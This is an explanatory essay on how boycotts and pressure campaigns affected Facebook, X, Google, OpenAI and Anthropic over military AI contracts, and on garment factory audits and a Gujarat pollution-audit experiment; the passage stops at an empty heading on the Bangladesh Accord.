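Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers and relied less on the famous ones than people might expect. The hundred biggest spenders contributed 16 percent of its $18.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2020, according to a New York Times article in the Deccan Herald. That is about $3 billion, or $1 billion a month. If all hundred had stopped advertising for all of July and nobody had taken their place, Facebook would have lost a little under 5 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

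Only nine of Facebook's hundred largest advertisers formally joined the boycott. The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* cites estimates from Pathmatics, an ad-tracking firm, that the top hundred spent 12 percent less in July than the top hundred had a year earlier. The pandemic may have caused some of that drop. Fortune (2020) reported an analyst's forecast that Facebook would lose $200 million in July, about 1 percent of its quarterly revenue.

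Facebook also sells its advertising space by auction, which reduces the loss when a big brand leaves. Suppose a soft drink company would have paid a hypothetical $10 to show an advertisement a thousand times, and a local bakery takes the space for $9 instead. Facebook loses $1 rather than $10.

Facebook's advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July was 10 percent higher than a year before. Revenue for the full quarter passed $21 billion, and in the first quarter of 2021 it passed $26 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but investors had little to worry about. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reportedly told staff that Facebook wouldn't change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue".

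An AI developer that earns much of its money from a few large business customers would have more to fear from such a campaign.

### Ten demands and what became of them

Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists the campaign's demands, which ranged from hiring one executive to cleaning up political speech. Most of the middle column below comes from Stop Hate for Profit (2021), which reviewed Facebook's response a year later.

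| Demand | Facebook's response by June 2021 | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A civil rights expert among the top executives | Hired a vice president who did not report to senior staff | Yes |
| Regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Promised audits but had not completed them | Yes, if published |
| An audit and refunds for advertisers whose ads ran beside content later removed | Promised an audit; the organisers recorded no refunds | Yes |
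| Remove extremist and conspiracy groups | Removed some, including parts of the anti-government Boogaloo movement | Mostly for public groups |
| Change policies to reduce radicalization | Banned Holocaust denial and calls to harass people | The rules, yes; enforcement, partly |
| Stop recommending hateful groups | Stopped recommending groups tied to violence, then all political groups | Partly, with test accounts |
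| Flag hateful posts in private groups for human review | The organisers recorded no change | No |
| End politicians' exemptions and remove false claims about voting | Ended one exemption on paper, but still did not fact-check politicians | The rules, yes; enforcement, partly |
| Expert teams to review identity-based hate | Replied that trained reviewers already did this | No |
| Live help for people facing severe harassment | No meaningful action that the organisers knew of | Yes |

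The organisers understood that vague demands were a problem. On June 29, after Facebook's first offers, Stop Hate for Profit (2020) gave advertisers ten questions to ask the company. The question on audits was whether the auditor would have no financial ties to Facebook and finish by the end of the year, and whether Facebook would publish the results.

Facebook's first offers included an audit by the Media Rating Council, an advertising industry body, as Reuters' *Facebook agrees to audit its hate speech controls* (2020) reported. The organisers were wary because Facebook had announced audits before, "only for them to die privately when public attention moved on." A year later the council's audit was still unfinished. Facebook had also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check its published figures on harmful content, and in 2022 it released their finding that it had calculated the figures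 fairly.

That is useful, but the campaign had asked for auditors to consider what civil rights groups regarded as hate as well as what broke Facebook's own rules. An accountant can confirm that a company has counted violations correctly even if its rules are far too lenient.

The figures can also mislead when they are accurate. Clegg (2020), in *Facebook Does Not Benefit from Hate*, defended the company by noting that it found nearly 90 percent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 24 percent about two years earlier. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 100, 90 of which it found itself. Its score is 90 percent, although 900 posts are still up. To judge how well Facebook was doing, outsiders needed to know how many hateful posts it missed.

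Campaigners could sometimes test enforcement from the outside. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after a decade of lobbying by the ADL and others. The ADL then reported explicit examples, but Facebook took none of them down, and the ADL gave the company a "D". This kind of test is easy to run and persuasive, but it works only for posts that testers can see, which excludes posts in private groups they haven't joined.

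### Did it work?

Stop Hate for Profit calls the campaign's success "unmistakable" and credits it with the civil rights post, a team to study racial bias in algorithms, the release of a critical civil rights audit, and action against Boogaloo. But on the page listing its demands, it describes Facebook's progress towards them as "minimal at best". The claim of success is mostly about attention and first steps, rather than whether Facebook did what the campaign had asked.

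Sceptics doubted the scale of the boycott. A consumer activist told Hill that many companies "hadn't really stopped advertising through Facebook", and Pathmatics found that some Unilever brands kept buying advertisements in July, though fewer. Procter & Gamble, whose withdrawal from YouTube in 2017 had helped to change that platform, never joined. Before the pause began, an analyst told Abril (2020, *Facebook ad boycott*) that the loss of a handful of advertisers would be "minor".

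The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue, as the sceptics say, but Facebook did make concessions. King's finding that companies concede mostly because of press coverage would help explain this, since the boycott was major news. It is hard to say how much the boycott achieved by itself. Facebook had promised the civil rights audit in 2018, and it made its larger changes to groups after the pause, when it also faced pressure over the presidential election and then the attack on the Capitol.

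Facebook withstood much of the campaign's pressure. It offered an executive, audits and some new rules, but refused or ignored several of the demands that would have changed how the site worked. It also belonged to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) had set up in 2019 to agree on which content was unfit to appear beside advertisements. Hill found that Facebook used its membership to show advertisers that it met their standards without having to accept the campaign's demands.

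The organisers thought some of their biggest wins came from companies they hadn't targeted. In June 2020, Reddit adopted its first sitewide policy against hate and banned a large pro-Trump forum. The organisers later rated it above Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. They believed other platforms wanted to avoid becoming the next target. This is plausible, though those platforms were also responding to the same protests and election.

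Some of the gains at Facebook have since eroded. In January 2025 its parent company, now called Meta, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The program was older than the boycott, so ending it didn't reverse a concession from 2020, but it left little point in demanding that Facebook fact-check American politicians. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, where the campaign had won some of its clearest changes. Facebook had always been free to rewrite those rules, and by then it faced no large boycott by advertisers.

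### Twitter lost the money and kept its course

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut its trust and safety staff heavily and later renamed it X. Many advertisers left over the changes, and this time the loss was large. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That September he said it was down 60 percent in the United States and blamed mainly the ADL. Twitter had depended much more than Facebook on big brands and had fewer small businesses to replace them.

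X did not return to its old rules. It gave advertisers more control over which posts their ads appeared beside, which protects brands but leaves the posts up. Hill reports that X, like Meta, has made its definition of hateful conduct more permissive. In November 2023, Musk publicly used an obscenity to tell the departing advertisers to go away.

A larger financial loss therefore didn't produce a larger concession. Musk had taken Twitter private, so he had no falling share price to explain to outside stockholders, and he had bought it partly to loosen its rules. In terms of the concession rule, he saw giving in as very harmful to his aims. Many advertisers may also have wanted only to keep their brands away from offensive posts. If so, they had no reason to bargain over policy once they had left.

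### The lawsuit against the advertisers

X sued in August 2024, alleging that the WFA and major advertisers had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott and withhold billions of dollars. The WFA closed GARM that same month.

In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case. Under American antitrust law, a company that sues must show that its loss came from reduced competition, because businesses often lose customers for lawful reasons. Boyle found that X had shown only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods. The ruling held even if X had lost revenue or been forced to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

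X still got something it wanted when it settled with the WFA in July. The WFA said it would not revive GARM or create a similar program, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

X has appealed against the dismissal of its claims against ten advertisers, with the Justice Department's support, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute has also criticised Boyle's reasoning. It argues that if the boycott unlawfully reduced competition, X's losses would count as the kind of harm antitrust law covers, but takes no position on whether competition suffered. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal was pending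 in autumn 2026.

### The government's case against the agencies

In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, agencies that buy advertising space for brands, of colluding since 2018 on common "brand safety" standards and using them to steer money away from disfavored political views. According to the FTC (2026), this collusion had distorted the country's public square. All three agencies settled. Havas settled later, and an earlier settlement covered Omnicom and IPG, so the six largest agencies are now under orders, the FTC says.

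The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, bars the agency for ten years from agreeing with rival agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary. Dentsu also may not use its own lists that exclude publishers for their political views or for failing to meet another organisation's journalistic standards. A client may still give Dentsu such a list, but Dentsu may not offer it to another client. Dentsu admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tried the allegations.

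The order binds the agency, not campaigners or brands, so a civil rights group can still ask companies to stop advertising on a platform, and a company can still tell its agency to stop placing its ads there. But Stop Hate for Profit needed hundreds of companies to pause publicly in the same month, and X's appeal gives their lawyers a reason to advise against that.

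## Protests over military contracts at Google and OpenAI

The campaigns over military AI put pressure on Google and OpenAI through their own engineers and users rather than through advertisers. Both companies had agreed to supply AI to the American military, and people could understand and object to that without knowing how the technology worked.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage as part of choosing targets. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. Several people resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

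That June, Google also published a set of AI Principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google could still sell other things to the military. But it was a real concession, and Google did leave Maven. The program continued without Google, and the data company Palantir later supplied a Maven Smart System, which until 2026 included Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

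Google removed the pledge on February 4, 2025, after almost seven years. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that a spokesperson, asked for comment, sent a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with standards including international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It is hard to think of anything that would clearly break the new promise, whereas an outsider who learned that Google was building a weapon would have known it had broken the old pledge.

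### Why the second revolt failed

Google had taken on much more government business since 2018. It had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to Creative Collaboration's *580+ Google employees including DeepMind researchers urge Pichai* (2026). In 2021 it had also joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the deal bars both companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. The sums on offer keep growing, and the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $54.6 billion for one autonomous warfare group, according to The Next Web.

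Staff had since lost power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies think AI may replace engineers. She added that Google had learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication. It closed its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made organising harder. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

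Employees tried again in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On April 27, more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with it said in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

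Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this statement places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

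The employees' letter also raised the problem that Google can't monitor what the military does with Gemini on classified networks, which have no connection to the outside. Anyone can understand a contract to supply the military with AI, but misuse of that AI on those networks would be a failure hidden even from Google.

The dispute has continued inside Google without changing the deal. A director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI lab DeepMind who had worked on saving electricity in power grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Breese credits her with helping to force Google to back down over gagging former staff,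 a smaller issue than the contract she resigned over.

On November 12, two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot of roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff. Google had talked with the unions about voluntary recognition, but a union officer said the company treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith. Management would have to negotiate with a recognised union, which staff lacked in both revolts, but that wouldn't necessarily give them a say over which customers Google takes on.

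### OpenAI takes the work Anthropic refused

Google's second deal followed a much louder fight over OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to build AI prototypes for the military, and Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the request.

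On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply the Pentagon's classified networks instead.

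QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, had already started in January over political donations, notably those from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. OpenAI's Pentagon deal gave the campaign a fresher complaint and a far bigger audience. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that the organisers accused Altman of accepting terms that allowed "killer robots and mass surveillance", and suggested other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Google signed its own Pentagon deal eight weeks later, on terms that legal experts considered more permissive than OpenAI's.

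When OpenAI announced stricter wording on Monday, March 2, Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The next day, about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, far fewer than the 500 that organizers claimed for a general anti-AI march the week before. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* found that their worries ranged from surveillance to data centers, billionaires and human extinction. The protest came too late to cause Monday's change, though OpenAI may have expected it because QuitGPT had announced it in advance. Later that week OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards, but it has added no later change to its page on the agreement.

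### Before and after March 2

OpenAI published extracts from its contract with the Defense Department in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department.

| Subject | First version | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
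| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The row on bought data matters most. American law restricts how the government can spy on its citizens, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers. With AI, an agency could combine purchases such as phone locations and shopping records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The new wording covers this practice, which a ban on unlawful surveillance does not, so the critics won a substantive change.

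The agreement still has gaps. The ban covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which might not include information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. The promise about the NSA doesn't appear in the new clauses OpenAI published, and OpenAI only reports that the department "affirmed" it. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further doubts about how far the company would go along with the government. Bullock thought OpenAI's terms gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance than Google's, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

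The contract's weapons terms forbid only what existing rules already forbid. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it runs them in data centers, and such a weapon would need the model on board. It also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. The data center argument seems right for a drone that has to work without a connection, but it is less reassuring for a system that picks targets remotely and sends them to a weapon.

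Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes a more general suspicion among observers that Hegseth had not given OpenAI the two assurances in any form that would bind him, since he had just refused to give them to Anthropic. Amodei was blunter in a leaked internal memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He wrote that before the amendment, as a competitor who had just lost the contract.

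OpenAI says it can check compliance itself, using automated filters and staff with security clearances. The public can't check compliance, and it learned of one disputed contract term only when records from a lawsuit emerged in September 2026. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a contract document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site that summarized the investigation. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its current contracts with OpenAI, but the public has only the two parties' word for what the contracts contain.

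### How many people quit ChatGPT?

QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and soon afterwards raised the figure to 2.5 million. Farrant reports that the earlier count included people who had cancelled a subscription, signed up on the website or only shared a boycott message. Cancellations could therefore be a small fraction of the total.

App data gives better evidence that something happened. Alberto's newsletter analysis, *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent after the deal. Downloads fell 13 percent, and one-star reviews rose 775 percent in a day. Claude climbed from outside the top 100 to first place in Apple's American app store. But nobody can tell how many people uninstalled ChatGPT without knowing how many do so on an ordinary day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription,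 and app store rankings reflect recent downloads rather than total users.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, of whom roughly 50 million paid. Alberto imagined that 10 million people left and that 5 percent of them had been paying about $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose 500,000 subscriptions worth $10 million a month, or 0.4 percent of the $2.5 billion in monthly revenue it needed to reach its 2026 target of $30 billion. If all 2.5 million people in QuitGPT's count had cancelled a $20 subscription, which they certainly hadn't, the loss would have been $50 million a month, or 2 percent.

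OpenAI's later results show no obvious damage. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $25 billion at the end of February to about $50 billion by late 2026. ChatGPT was still the fifth most visited website in the world in October.

Claude's gains are also hard to credit to the boycott. Alberto notes that Claude's share of daily American chatbot users tripled in February and implies that the Pentagon affair explains it. OpenAI announced its deal on the night of February 27, so nearly all of that month came before the backlash. ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69 to 45 percent in the year to January. The boycott probably sped up a shift that was happening anyway.

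### Customers, employees or a rival?

Lost revenue can't explain why OpenAI reopened its contract within three days, because the cancellations were small and the company could hardly have counted them by then. Customers may still have influenced the decision through publicity, as in the boycotts King studied, since furious reviews and a competitor at the top of the app store attract news coverage.

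Employees could act faster. Some OpenAI staff had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and at least one senior employee resigned over the deal. In a leaked memo, Amodei also attributed the original safeguards to employee pressure. He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees", whereas Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He apologized for the memo's tone, and he had good reason to belittle OpenAI's motives. But a company whose value depends on a limited number of researchers would be foolish to ignore them. The protesters evidently agreed, since they chalked "Quit your job!" on the street outside.

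Competition from Anthropic made pressure from users and researchers more threatening to OpenAI. Users could switch to Claude in minutes, and unhappy researchers had an obvious place to apply. Anthropic had just refused the terms that OpenAI accepted, so nobody could argue that every AI company would have accepted them.

Two months later, more employees protested at Google than had at OpenAI, but no comparable boycott followed and the protests changed nothing. This suggests that by 2026 employee anger alone wasn't enough, though the comparison is rough because Google is much larger and could point out that other companies had already signed. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google. Some Google employees hadn't heard of the letter.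 A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that management seemed to hope that people had "moved on" after the uproar over OpenAI.

Staff dissent and bad press most likely moved OpenAI, and a credible rival most likely made it worry about both. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so neither side gave up much by writing that down. The Pentagon had just thrown out one supplier and had reason to accommodate the next. OpenAI kept the contract itself, which was what many of the boycotters objected to.

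### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost much more than the one contract Google lost when it walked away from Maven. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated March 3, the first time it had done this to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two separate legal powers.

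The courts have split over the two designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked one of them, along with the wider ban. She held that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling keeps limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

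Because of this, managers at any company facing a campaign like the one against Maven now have to consider whether the government will retaliate if they concede, as well as the contract they would give up. Beatrice Nolan notes that Google can cite this risk in defense of its own deal. A campaign therefore has to threaten a larger loss than before to get the same result, or ask for something the Pentagon will accept, as OpenAI's critics in effect did.

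Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

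## Clothing factories and the audits that missed danger

A shopper can check a T-shirt's fabric and seams, but can't tell from the shirt whether the people who sewed it could have escaped a fire. The brand may not know either, because it usually buys from factories that other companies own. Since the 1990s, many brands have responded to campaigns about these factories by relying on paid inspectors. Two of the industry's worst disasters then happened in buildings that inspectors had already visited.

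### The campaign against Nike

Nike began making shoes in Indonesia in 1988 in one factory. It later used 11 footwear factories and 22 that made clothing and equipment, which together employed more than 155,000 people, according to Green Left's *Nike forced into self-criticism*. Korean or Taiwanese contractors owned most of the factories.

Campaigners needed witnesses such as Cicih Sukaesih, who lost her job at an Indonesian Nike supplier after organising a successful strike for the minimum wage and better conditions. *Cicih Sukaesih’s North America Nike Tour* describes how a coalition that included Global Exchange, Amnesty International and the Canadian Auto Workers then sponsored her speaking tour.

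*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) later measured what such campaigns did for Indonesian workers. It compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists had targeted. Indonesia's real minimum wage doubled in the same period, so wages would have risen anyway. If real wages rose by 40 percent at the targeted exporters and by 25 percent at similar exporters elsewhere (both numbers are invented), comparing the two groups would credit the campaign with only the extra 15 points, because the minimum wage applied to everyone.

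The campaigns led to large real wage increases. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the campaigns and the minimum wage together raised real wages by 50 percent for unskilled workers at targeted plants.

Despite higher wages, the campaigns had no significant effect on employment in textiles, footwear and clothing, according to Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*. They also found that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. Plants targeted by the campaigns were more likely to close, and some probably left Indonesia, but the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. The published paper also found lower investment and falling profits.

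The surviving plants were hiring while world demand for shoes and clothes was growing, so the same campaign might eliminate more jobs in a shrinking industry. Workers whose factories closed gained nothing if the new jobs went to other people. Still, this is unusually good evidence that a pressure campaign helped the people it was meant to help.

Wages are fairly easy to check, because workers know what they earn and the law sets a minimum. Fire safety is harder to check, because a locked exit makes no difference until someone needs to use it.

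### A certificate three weeks before the fire

Brands responded to the campaigns by writing codes of conduct, which set rules for suppliers on matters such as pay, working hours and safety. They used auditing companies to check whether suppliers followed the rules. An auditor visited a factory, went through its paperwork and looked around, and a factory that passed could show the result to customers.

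One of the most respected certificates was SA8000. Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit, ran the standard, and a related body accredited the companies that issued certificates. One of those companies, RINA of Italy, certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, on August 20, 2012, after a RINA subcontractor audited it. Anyone in Europe who relied on the certificate was trusting four organisations, and only the subcontractor had sent anyone to the factory.

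A fire at a Karachi factory on September 11 killed more than 250 workers, Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that many of them died behind locked exits. Survivors also spoke of barred windows.

The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, said an independent company had also audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*). KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith.

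RINA says the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights network, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Both accounts could be true, since the factory may have looked safe on the day of the audit. But if a factory can pass by putting up extinguishers just for the audit, its certificate is very weak evidence that it is safe on other days.

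The certificate may even have done harm. The owners' lawyer used it as evidence that they had run the factory properly, according to a New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fight for justice continues eight years on from garment factory fire* includes the argument that the certificate left the owners and KiK with no incentive to improve safety. That is probably overstated, since a fire is ruinous for an owner with or without a certificate. But KiK could point to the certificate instead of asking more questions.

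Seven months later, on April 24, 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories for European buyers, but social audits covered working conditions rather than the strength of the building. IndustriALL, an international federation of trade unions, reports in *Thirteen years on* that cracks had appeared in the walls the day before the collapse, and that when workers raised the alarm, they were told the building was safe.

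### Why a paid inspector goes easy

Factories usually know when an auditor is coming, which gives them time to unlock doors. Auditors also tend to check only what is on their list, which at Rana Plaza didn't include the building's columns.

This problem gets worse when a factory chooses and pays its own auditor, because it can hire a different one after a bad report. An auditor who passes every factory gets more work, and a factory that only wants a pass has no reason to pay for careful measurements. Prices then fall until auditors can't afford to do the job properly. The same conflict of interest exists in financial accounting and credit ratings, and can arise for independent evaluators of AI models if developers choose and pay them.

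Accidents are too rare to keep auditors honest. Suppose one unsafe factory in a thousand has a deadly fire each year, and an auditor wrongly passes 15 unsafe factories a year. A fire would expose one of those false passes about once in 67 years, so the auditor has much more to fear from losing a customer next month.

This reasoning is convincing, but two disasters can't show how often auditors get things wrong. To measure that, somebody has to visit the same factories soon after the auditors and compare the results.

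### The experiment in Gujarat

Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, for pollution rather than fire safety. About nine in ten of the plants that filed audits in their study made textiles.

In 1995, farmers sued the Indian state of Gujarat over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and by 2009 the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

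For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their study covered all 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities that needed this kind of audit. They randomly moved 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
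|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did one at the old price would have lost around 16,000 rupees, which suggests that many didn't take all the measurements.

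Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants on the old system, whose auditors had no warning that their work might be re-checked. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

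Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, which are soot and dust in the air. The re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Auditors often seem to have written down a number that would attract no attention, whatever the plant was emitting.

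Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system were false passes, where the auditor reported a level within the limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, about 5 percent were. The new auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit, so the reform didn't end the cheating completely.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The new system therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. The higher fee alone doesn't explain the result either, because it was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, and an auditor who had been inventing numbers would have had to spend about 26,000 more to start measuring.

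About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant). Duflo and colleagues describe this elsewhere as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect is less certain than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

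The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, but many of them stayed above the legal limit, so the share of readings within it hardly rose. These plants had the strongest reason to pollute less, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

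The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped just when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody re-checks the readings, for example, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose.

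Gujarat's regulator, which had helped to run the experiment, adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not started the independent re-checks, according to 3ie. Those re-checks may be the most important safeguard, but a former official said that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. The regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but kept their existing rules.

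### The Bangladesh Accord

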